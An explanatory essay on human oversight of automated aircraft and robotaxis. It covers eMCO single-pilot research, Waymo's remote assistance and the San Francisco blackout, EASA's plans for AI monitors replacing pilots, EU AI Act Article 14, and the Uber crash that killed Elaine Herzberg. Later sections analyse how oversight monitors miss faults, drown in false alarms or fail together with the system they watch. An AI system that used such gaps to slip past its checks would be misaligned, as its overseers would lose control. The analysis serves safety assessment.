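Zon and Roelen report that 80% of these crews, or four of the five pilots who flew alone, had high fatigue levels. The participants had slept for about 3.6 hours, and the pilots flying couldn't use their usual remedies, such as coffee or snacks. Without crews flying normally for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone. With so few pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from 28% to 99%. The pilots' accounts afterwards are more worrying than the percentage,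 because several believed they had briefly nodded off, and some had moved less than they wanted to for fear of waking their colleague.

News that their destination had closed cut short the rest period for three of the crews. An engine caught fire three minutes later. By then, the resting pilots whose sleep was measured had been awake for about four minutes. People who have just woken up think less clearly, an effect called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. These crews still completed the urgent firefighting steps about as fast as the two crews whose resting pilot had been awake for an hour. In one of the three, the resting pilot decided he wasn't fit to help, and his colleague dealt with the fire alone.

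This is mildly encouraging for eMCO, but the sample is tiny. Even if all five crews had performed perfectly, the result would only have ruled out a failure rate above 45%, at 95% confidence. The sleepers whose brain activity was recorded also woke from light sleep in the morning. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably have affected them more.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the A350 experiment, in which the pilot in command rested while the other pilot flew. Each crew flew two flights, one with a passenger whose condition kept changing and one in which two hydraulic systems failed. After returning to the cockpit, the resting pilot was supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes to allow for sleep inertia.

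In 8 of the 18 flights, the pilot flying began diverting to another airport without waiting for the commander. Crews later changed four of those decisions. One pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that it had closed because of the wind, and realised this only when discussing the choice with the commander.

One pilot with failing hydraulics waited for the captain to take part in the decision, and meanwhile kept flying towards Iceland and away from the airports in Britain. Most crews coped with the workload, and the returning pilots generally caught up quickly using the aircraft's displays. But in five of the nine flights with the sick passenger, the returning pilots joined in before their 15 minutes were up. They hadn't been asleep, so the wait may have seemed pointless, but a captain who wakes to a real emergency would have an even stronger reason to ignore the wait.

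### "Currently not be demonstrated"

Zon and Roelen concluded that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated" for eMCO. EASA states the result more cautiously on its project page, where it takes today's cockpit as the reference, mentions the limits of the research, and says that equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

This is different from showing that eMCO is unsafe, for which the researchers would have needed evidence that one waking pilot does worse than two. They have some evidence of this, since existing equipment detects incapacitation later than a colleague would and nothing yet replaces cross-checking. Other questions remain open. Four of eight diversions were corrected, for example, but a normal crew might also change its first choice fairly often, and no normal crew flew the same scenarios.

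Larger experiments could have narrowed the uncertainty, but they would have been expensive. If two-pilot crews mishandled 1% of a certain kind of emergency and lone pilots 2%, an experiment would need about 2,300 crews of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A regulator can't wait for an experiment that large, so most of the case for eMCO would have to rest on the design of the new systems.

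The manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have pilot monitoring, but didn't describe how it worked or what it could detect. They also gave no details of the systems meant to help a waking pilot catch up. An Airbus presentation from December 2022 lists goals such as managing drowsiness, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break, but according to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, manufacturers have not explained how they will achieve them.

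A manufacturer could fairly object that the researchers tested eMCO without the equipment that is supposed to make it safe, which limits what anyone can conclude about future aircraft. But this doesn't help the application, because whoever wants to remove the pilot has to prove that doing so is safe. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its system secret, but assessors can't give it credit for equipment they haven't seen.

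### The unions' response and EASA's change of plan

The European Cockpit Association welcomed the finding. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* quotes Juan-Carlos Lozano, the association's technical board director, as saying that the push for eMCO "is commercially driven" and doesn't address any gap in safety. He is probably right about the motive, since the stated aim is to need fewer pilots on long flights. But a cheaper operation can still be safe, and pilots have a commercial interest too. Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours. They found no sign of such a change, and eMCO would add equipment and training costs.

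Lozano also wants new cockpit technology to complement two pilots, not replace either of them. EASA has adopted a similar position for now. Its rulemaking will concentrate on developing advanced cockpit systems and introducing them on two-pilot flights. EASA says a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors alertness, reduces workload and protects against security threats might eventually make new ways of operating possible, but only after the technology has proved beneficial in normal two-pilot flying. The agency gives no date for returning to eMCO. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, notes that the agency's January 2025 safety plan had already called for changes to the cockpit first.

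Two-pilot flights are a good place to test some of this equipment. If the survey is roughly right, 100 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year would produce about 800 cases of subtle incapacitation annually, but only about one case of sudden, complete incapacitation. Engineers could check whether the monitor detected the subtle cases that the other pilot noticed. Two-pilot flights can't show how one pilot copes alone, because the second pilot corrects the first one's mistakes.

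### The rescues nobody records

If the pilot who chose Lisbon had been on a real flight, the captain would have corrected the mistake, the aircraft would have landed elsewhere, and no accident database would have recorded the error. Accident records therefore leave out most of the accidents that people prevented.

This can make the people in a system look like its weakest part. Suppose an airline's aircraft have 1,000 dangerous malfunctions, and the pilots deal with 990 of them but mishandle 10, which end in crashes. Investigators would list pilot error in all 10. Removing the pilots without an equally good replacement could lead to 1,000 crashes, but a reader of the reports might conclude that it would prevent the 10.

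People often say that human error causes up to 80% of air accidents. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, compares those accidents with the flights on which pilots manage malfunctions. Between 2007 and 2016, jet airliners made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. At 80%, human error would have played a part in about 310 of them. Observers in cockpits had found that pilots manage a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, which would be 49 million flights over the same period. On these figures, pilots managed malfunctions on about 157,000 flights for every accident involving human error.

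Most of those malfunctions were surely minor, so the ratio doesn't measure how many accidents pilots prevented. But if only one in 157,000 of those flights would have crashed without a pilot's intervention, pilots would have prevented as many accidents as people contributed to. Automation would handle many of the malfunctions as well as a person would, and nobody has measured how many it would handle worse.

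Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American data on how often a second pilot landed the plane safely after the other became incapacitated. From 1980 to 1989, this happened in all 51 cases of an airline pilot becoming incapacitated in flight. In charter flying and similar work, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they come from accident data, and a charter pilot who fainted briefly and recovered may never have appeared in them. Still, 51 safe landings out of 51 are strong evidence that the second pilot is worth having.

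The claim that human error causes 94% of car crashes, which companies and officials have often repeated, has a similar flaw. It comes from a 2015 summary that Santokh Singh wrote for NHTSA, based on 5,470 American crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators had assigned each crash a "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events leading to it, and in 94% of cases that was something the driver did or failed to do. Singh warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash. If a driver pulls out of a junction where a hedge hides oncoming traffic and hits another car, the critical reason may be the driver's failure to see that car, even though cutting the hedge would have prevented the crash.

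Even if drivers cause 94% of crashes, automation wouldn't necessarily prevent 94%. Using the same survey, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS estimated in 2020 that automated cars would avoid only about a third of crashes if they saw better than people and couldn't be impaired by alcohol or drowsiness, but otherwise drove as people do. To avoid most of the rest, the cars would also have to make safer choices, such as driving more slowly than their passengers might like. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is consistent with this, because its cars are designed not to speed. Waymo's record is far better evidence for driverless cars than the 94% figure, because it also includes any crashes the cars cause.

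### When the alternative is an unconscious pilot

Some small aircraft can already land without a pilot's help. Autoland, made by the American electronics company Garmin, has been on sale since 2020. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can turn the system on by pressing a button, or it can turn itself on. It picks an airport based on the weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, tells air traffic control what it is doing, then lands and stops on the runway.

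Autoland needs much less safety evidence than a machine meant to replace a healthy pilot. Suppose it crashed on one landing in 100. For passengers who can't fly and whose only pilot is unconscious, it would turn almost certain death into a 99% chance of survival. But an airline that used the same system for 10,000 routine landings a year would have about 100 crashes.

The first reported use of Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after taking off from Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland landed it safely at an airport near Denver. The system had announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and early reports repeated this. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and chose to leave Autoland in control.

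If so, the alternative that day was a landing by two working pilots in difficult conditions, which is a much higher standard to beat. A single success is also very weak evidence of reliability, since at 95% confidence it rules out only success rates below 5%.

The system also has to stay off when nobody needs it. Suppose it took over by mistake on one flight in 1,000 and still crashed on one landing in 100. It would cause ten crashes per million flights. If each flight lasted an hour, the one-in-a-million rate above would mean only about one incapacitated pilot to rescue in those million flights. In practice, a healthy pilot can prevent these crashes by switching Autoland off.

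## The oversight that remains when nobody is at the controls

Nobody in a driverless taxi has the job of switching off the automation when it goes wrong, so any correction has to come from the car's own software or from people elsewhere. The public knew little about those people until 2026. Much of what it knows now comes from letters that robotaxi and truck companies wrote to a US senator, and from Waymo's account of an evening when its remote staff couldn't keep up.

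### What remote staff do

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the workers who assist its cars are in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts called the arrangement a safety issue. The day before, he had sent Waymo and six other companies questions about their remote staff.

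Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff advise a truck much as a dispatcher advises a human driver, for example about an unusual road closure. The truck follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so.

Waymo's cars send a request when they encounter an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when the software could confidently proceed. The request goes to an agent in a shared pool, who answers a question or suggests a path and then returns to the pool. Requests range from simple checks, such as whether a car is clean, to finding a way around an obstacle. Agents don't watch the cars between requests. A senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and talks to the police.

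Advice differs from remote driving mainly in how much delay it can tolerate. According to Waymo's reply, a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. Someone driving from the Philippines would see the road a quarter of a second late, and their steering would reach the car another quarter of a second later. In that half second, a car going 30 miles an hour travels 22 feet, not counting the person's reaction time. With advice, the car keeps monitoring the road and can reject a suggested path if a cyclist has since moved into it.

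| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | One-way delay | Where the staff are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but they can make a stopped car creep off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | US and Philippines |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed | US |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | US |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | US |
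| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | US |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives the delays for May Mobility and for Zoox's worst case, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, but the car is under direct human control while they drive it. Waymo said in February that it had never used its creeping tool outside training.

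Waymo says its cars' requests to remote staff aren't meant for avoiding collisions. An answer takes a few seconds on average, so the extra tenth of a second when the agent is in the Philippines matters much less than how quickly and accurately the agent assesses the scene. Markey's office argues that every millisecond also counts when remote staff only give advice, which would be true if the cars relied on them in an emergency.

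All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors, but if it asks a question because its software can't identify something, it may have no way to check the answer. This seems to have happened when a remote assistant gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus's signals.

If the connection drops, Waymo's cars should keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. An Aurora truck that gets no reply should pull off the freeway. After a collision, a Waymo should pull over whether or not a person has confirmed the crash. In its reply, Waymo doesn't explain what the car does if someone may be trapped underneath, the situation Cruise's software got wrong in 2023.

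### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it has more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, which works out to about one agent for every 43 cars. In the same letter, it declined to give its operator-to-vehicle ratio, calling it confidential. The actual ratio changes through the day because some cars are parked or charging.

The letter also gives weekly totals of 400,000 trips and more than 4 million miles, or about 34 trips and 340 miles per agent per hour. If every trip produced one request that took 30 seconds, each agent would be busy for 17 minutes of every hour. But nobody outside the company can check that assumption, because Waymo, like the other six companies, refused to disclose how often its cars need help.

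Markey's office says this hides how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests isn't material, because its software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Waymo has a point, since a company whose cars request help whenever there is slight doubt would look worse than one whose cars carry on despite it. It would be more useful to know how often an answer changes what the car does, how often the answer is wrong, and how long the slowest 1% of answers take.

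Another concern in the report is that half of Waymo's agents, those in the Philippines, need only a Philippine driving licence. Road rules differ between the two countries, although Waymo says it trains these agents in local American rules and recertifies all its agents every six months. The report also raises the question of whether the assistant in the school bus case had a US licence. That assistant was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence that overseas staff make more mistakes.

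In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide. That is worth checking, but it doesn't show how often the remote agents are right. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for delay, and for reporting. The evidence so far suggests that the reporting standards would be the most valuable part.

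### When hundreds of cars need help at once

A small pool of agents can serve thousands of cars because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. Suppose 70 agents can each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends 50 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number will exceed 70 in only about three of every thousand minutes, so almost every car gets a quick answer.

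Now suppose a power cut adds 40 requests a minute. The fleet then sends 90 a minute and the agents answer 70, so the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the 80% rise in demand has lengthened the wait for a new request from seconds to more than eight minutes. These numbers are invented, but Waymo had this kind of backlog in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

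A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities commission this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars get past them without notable trouble |
| 3 pm | Waymo's own facilities have lost power, so it begins sending some cars back to the depot |
| 5 pm | Requests for help rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
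| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark lights in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases the software also requests confirmation from a person, a precaution left over from the company's early days. The car stays where it is until it gets confirmation, and some cars waited at intersections that day.

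Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with that percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were driving in the area, so it probably confused stops with cars.

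SFCTA also reports that at least three of the stalled cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City staff trying to reach Waymo once waited almost an hour. Waymo's crash record would not include delays to emergency services, even if someone died as a result.

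Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, but it makes the event more important for judging oversight. It is sensible for one car to stop and wait for advice when its software can't handle a situation, but when hundreds do so at once, they block the road and sometimes each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff handle each car separately.

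Waymo says it now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars need less confirmation there. These fixes should help in the next power cut but may do little in an earthquake or a flood, when the cars would meet different problems. Zoox described a more general remedy to Markey, putting fewer robotaxis on the road when its remote staff are overloaded.

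Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue to address in its current rulemaking. That is hard to accept given the delay to the ambulance. But Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets when officials asked how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later.

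### EASA's two designs for flying without a pilot

An aircraft can't stop and wait for an answer, so whatever replaces the pilot's supervision must work immediately. EASA's June 2026 draft concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, describes two designs for this. The details here come from a secondary account, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, which covers only the draft's opening chapters.

EASA proposes remote oversight at Level 3A, where a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. As at Waymo, that person doesn't watch each vehicle all the time. However, Waymo's agents mostly help a car that has hesitated, while EASA's remote supervisor may have to override an aircraft in flight.

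At Level 3B, where no person is involved in the operation, EASA proposes delegated oversight, in which a separate "operational oversight system" does the monitoring a human would otherwise do. As an invented example, suppose an AI system flies a cargo aircraft while a second system independently tracks its position, fuel and height above the ground. If the aircraft strays towards a mountain, the second system could take over and climb, or divert to the nearest suitable runway.

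Engineers have long used simple monitors of this kind, and many are very reliable. Emulating a watchful pilot is a much bigger task. A pilot might notice that the aircraft is following its flight plan perfectly into a storm that the planners didn't anticipate, but a monitor that only compared the aircraft with its plan would not detect the problem.

EASA is still exploring how this should work. The agenda for its August 2025 conference lists a panel on human oversight at Level 3, with speakers from Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce (EASA, 2025). According to the secondary account, EASA intends both designs to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

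### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
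- decide not to use it, or override what it does
- interrupt it so that it comes to a safe stop

The developer has to match the oversight measures to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. An aircraft in flight can stop safely only by landing.

But Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older safety laws, including motor vehicles and aircraft, from most of the Act's requirements and leaves them to sector rules. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law, and Article 109 amends the regulation under which the EU made its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. These amendments require authorities writing new technical rules on AI safety components to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

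A passenger therefore can't demand a human supervisor for a robotaxi by citing Article 14 of the EU AI Act alone. An authority that only has to take a requirement into account has more freedom than one that must apply it word for word. EASA says the Act must be applied coherently with aviation's safety rules and certification processes. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 covers AI only up to Level 2, so how Article 14 should work without a pilot is still undecided.

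### Whether a machine can do the watching

Delegating oversight to a second computer does not satisfy a strict reading of Article 14. The article refers to natural persons who can interpret and override the system while it is in use, so a computer that imitates a human would not qualify. The monitor might make the aircraft safer, but it would be another part of the automation, and a person would still need to oversee both the monitor and the system it monitors.

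On a looser reading, the law requires people to keep effective control, which they can do without following each flight. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, describes a model in which people control the system as a whole by deciding whether to use it, but need not monitor each process. Under this model, engineers could set the monitor's limits, an airline could review its records, and EASA could withdraw its approval. Supporters can point out that Article 14 requires measures suited to a system's autonomy. If a monitor responds in one second and a remote person needs thirty, insisting on the person could make the flight more dangerous.

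Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, gave a version of the looser reading when EASA was developing its first concept paper. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, he said that full oversight of the design phase would be mandatory at every level, and that "none of these cases will fully escape human oversight", even at 3B. That makes the term so broad that it would cover a bridge in use, because people oversaw its design.

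I think the looser reading can work, but only if named people receive the monitor's results while the fleet is in service and can stop it quickly. Those people would then provide the human oversight, with the monitor as one of their tools. Without them, "human oversight" would be a misleading description of Level 3B, however good the monitor was.

### Evidence for the oversight itself

A company that relies on remote staff or a monitor in its safety case has to show that they work, just as it does for brakes. Missing alerts are the easiest thing to overlook. A remote supervisor who acts only on alerts can't correct a mistake that the software doesn't detect. Measuring how well staff respond to alerts therefore doesn't account for the times when the vehicle should have sent one and didn't.

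False alarms are a problem too. Suppose an unpiloted aircraft has a dangerous fault once every 10,000 flight hours, and its monitor raises a false alarm once every 100 hours. The supervisor will see about 100 false alarms for every real one, and may well start to dismiss them. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but cause it to miss more real faults. To show, at 95% confidence, that the monitor misses no more than 1% of real faults, engineers would need about 300 faults in a row without a miss. They can simulate faults, but only the kinds they have thought of.

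After an alert, a remote supervisor needs time to understand what is happening. If the alert and the link take 2 seconds and understanding the situation takes 20, a car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly 1,000 feet before the supervisor decides anything. A safety case should therefore not count remote oversight as protection against sudden collisions. An airliner at cruising height may have a few minutes, but the supervisor starts out knowing less about the flight than a resting co-pilot who flew the first half.

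Each supervisor may also oversee several vehicles. Suppose one person oversees 30 drones, each drone raises an alert every ten hours, and each alert takes five minutes to handle. While the supervisor handles one alert, there is a 22% chance that another drone will need help. If a thunderstorm reaches all 30 at once, the supervisor can't deal with them all, so each drone needs a safe response that doesn't depend on hearing from the supervisor.

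The storm and the San Francisco power cut both show why oversight has to be independent of the fault it is meant to catch. The power cut darkened the traffic lights, which led to the requests, and hit Waymo's own facilities. It also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blames the delays on the backlog of requests, not on lost connections, but a longer outage could have caused both a backlog and lost connections. Waymo's four remote centres are far apart, which protects it if one of them loses power, but not if demand exceeds their combined capacity.

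Delegated oversight has the same weakness. Suppose a flying system fails dangerously once every 100,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1 failure in 10,000:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures. But if 1% of the failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both systems use the same faulty sensor, disasters will happen about 100 times as often as the target allows.

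To show from service experience that the monitor misses no more than 1 failure in 10,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 30,000 failures in a row. That would take 3 billion flight hours, the same number needed to test the 10⁻⁹ target directly. The case for a monitor therefore has to rest mainly on its design, including separate sensors, a separate power supply and software that a different team built from different data.

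Someone needs the power to take a whole fleet out of service. In San Francisco, Mayor Daniel Lurie had to phone Waymo's chief executive and ask him to get the cars off the road, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. The executive agreed, but a company might refuse such a request, as Waymo did when the Austin school district asked it to suspend service around school buses. A regulator can suspend a permit, though California took three weeks to suspend Cruise's.

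An order to stop also has to be safe to carry out. If every car stopped where it was, the result could resemble the Wuhan failure of April 2026, when robotaxis halted on freeways. Waymo had its cars pull over and then return to their depots in waves, which is better but takes time. Smart Cities Dive reports that Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, and his co-authors want regulators to make companies rehearse emergencies in simulations. A rehearsal could measure how long the last car takes to leave the road, and whether an ambulance can get through in the meantime.

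Grounding unpiloted aircraft would be harder, because those already in the air would all need somewhere to land. If the fault was in the landing software, ordering them down immediately could cause the accidents the order was meant to prevent.

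## Whether safety alone can justify removing human control

Even if a company's cars drove better than people and its evidence satisfied every regulator, the argument would still need step 4, the claim that nothing other than safety requires a person at the controls. Some philosophers think safety matters so much that the law should eventually stop people from driving. Others think human control protects freedom, or keeps someone answerable when a machine kills, and that a low crash rate can't do either.

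### The case against human drivers

The best-known argument against human driving comes from two philosophers at Monash University in Australia, Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. Its premises are roughly these:

1. People may risk their own lives, but they have much less right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it.
2. Society tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because people need to travel. It doesn't tolerate extra danger that travel doesn't require, which is why it bans drunk driving.
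3. Once driverless cars are less dangerous to others than human drivers are, anyone who takes the wheel adds danger that travel doesn't require.

Therefore driving will become wrong, and the law should eventually forbid it.

Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving becomes unacceptable once they are. Taken literally, this leaves no period in which both kinds of driving are acceptable. In practice, they expect a long overlap because owners keep their cars for about a decade. They also expect lawsuits to speed up changes in the law. Someone hit by a driver who had switched off a safer automated system could sue that driver for negligence, or sue the manufacturer for offering manual control.

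The comparison with drunk driving is less exaggerated than it sounds. According to NHTSA, a driver at the usual American alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. After a rough adjustment for drink and drugs, Waymo's cars have about 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which means sober drivers have about four times as many. The Waymo comparison applies only to the streets where Waymo operates, and it includes injuries to the driver, who may have accepted the risk.

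In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey supply a step that they think Sparrow and Howard left out. They propose the principle that if two ways of reaching the same end are about equally available, effective and costly, people must not choose the one that is significantly more dangerous to others. They would count even a 5% or 10% higher risk as significant when it falls on a large population. The principle explains why drunk driving is wrong, since a drunk driver could have made the same journey sober. If correct, it also rules out human driving once automated cars are about as available, effective and costly as ordinary ones and significantly less dangerous to others.

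Those conditions are a long way off. Bhargava and Berkey are discussing cars at SAE Level 5, but today's robotaxis are only at Level 4. Cost is a problem too. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) points out that driving an old used car may stay cheaper for a while than traveling the same amount by robotaxi.

The third premise also fails for some drivers, since a machine that drives better than the average may still drive worse than most people. Someone who drives better than the machine protects others by taking the wheel. Sparrow and Howard accept that this matters to anyone who thinks society shouldn't trade one person's safety for another's. They reply that governments must set policy for everyone, and that machines that drive better than the average driver will soon drive better than the best.

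Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, reach a similar conclusion by asking why people accept the danger of traffic today. They argue that the risk is large enough that people accept it only in return for being able to travel by car themselves. If everyone could travel just as well with much less danger, the people exposed to a human driver would get nothing in return for the added risk. They would ban human driving from regular traffic, but they look for a way to reconcile the ban with people's fondness for driving.

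### Freedom and consent

A city can let driverless taxis operate without forbidding anyone to drive. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* makes this point to drivers who fear that accepting Waymo means losing their cars. This matters for step 4 because a company that wants to run driverless cars needs only permission to do so, not a ban on human driving. Someone can therefore reject everything Sparrow and Howard say about human driving and still have no objection to driverless cars.

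Libertarians can make a stronger objection to a ban by granting that people have a right not to face serious, needless danger but denying that ordinary driving violates it. They point out that people are now allowed to drive 100 miles just for fun. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites a 2024 US rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives that trip about a 1 in 840,000 chance of killing someone. Hardly anyone thinks the trip violates the rights of the people along the way. Once driverless cars are in use, a person who drives the same 100 miles would add even less danger, because a driverless car making the trip would also pose some risk.

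But legal limits on driving don't depend only on the total danger. A commuter who doubles the risk by speeding for five miles adds only a twentieth as much danger as the pleasure trip, but can still be fined. Speed limits forbid a dangerous way of making a journey even when the journey is otherwise safe enough. Whether people will one day see human driving as they see speeding depends partly on how much they lose by giving it up.

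Some people would lose a lot if they could no longer drive. *Driving Into the Future* describes the satisfaction of controlling one's own route on an open road, which a passenger doesn't get. Others would lose their work. But a right to travel doesn't automatically include a right to drive. In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) tried to derive a right to drive from freedom of movement and failed. His argument from consequences was more successful, though a right based on consequences can weaken as the alternatives get safer. The Conversation's *Driverless cars once they're on the road human drivers should be banned* compares driving with smoking, which many people enjoy but the law bans in public places to protect others. It suggests that enthusiasts could drive in places set aside for them.

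Critics of driverless cars can also appeal to consent. Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists informed consent and voluntary exposure among engineers' usual tests of an acceptable risk. Pedestrians have given no such consent to robotaxis, but they haven't consented to 16-year-old drivers either, and no vehicle could operate if every person on the street had a veto.

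The more practical question is who decides on everyone's behalf. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid service in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) treats such issues as collective decisions, which neither one moral theory nor a survey can settle. A lower crash rate is a good reason for a city to allow automated cars, but it doesn't give a company the authority to make that decision for the city.

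### Supervisors who stop watching

One compromise is to let the machine drive and keep a person in the seat to watch it. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this tends to disappoint. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, because even a motivated person can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and they get worse at taking over because they no longer practise. Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills* notes that a better robotaxi gives its safety driver less to do and so less practice for an emergency.

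In Waymo's own tests, drivers of its Level 3 system "over-trusted the technology" and didn't watch the road well enough to take over safely, according to a company report quoted in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*. Sparrow and Howard cite estimates that a person needs at least 2 seconds, and sometimes more than 30, to work out what is happening on the road.

A supervisor's declining attention can cancel out the safety gained by improving the car. Suppose a test car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its supervisor corrects 99% of them, leaving one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the car until it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor gets bored and corrects only 90%. That still leaves one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 miles.

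This doesn't mean the company should remove the supervisor. Without one, this car would make an uncorrected mistake every 10,000 miles, ten times as often as before. A distracted supervisor may still catch some mistakes, and even if the supervisor caught none, that wouldn't show that the car was safe by itself.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The most serious failure of this kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. An Uber test car approached at about 44 miles an hour with its automated system driving. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an automated test car.

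The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| Over the next four seconds | It keeps changing its classification, and each time discards its record of her movement |
| 1.2 seconds before | It recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second |
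| 0.2 seconds before | It sounds an alert and begins to slow |
| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez takes the wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez brakes |

Uber had programmed the one-second pause to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. Its engineers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, so the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. They had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while Uber's system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

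The car was about 350 feet away at first detection. At the car's speed, an alert driver could have stopped on a dry road in less than 200 feet, including the distance travelled during a second and a half of reaction time. Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone, though her lawyers later said that she was only listening to it. The NTSB found that she had looked down for most of the final six seconds.

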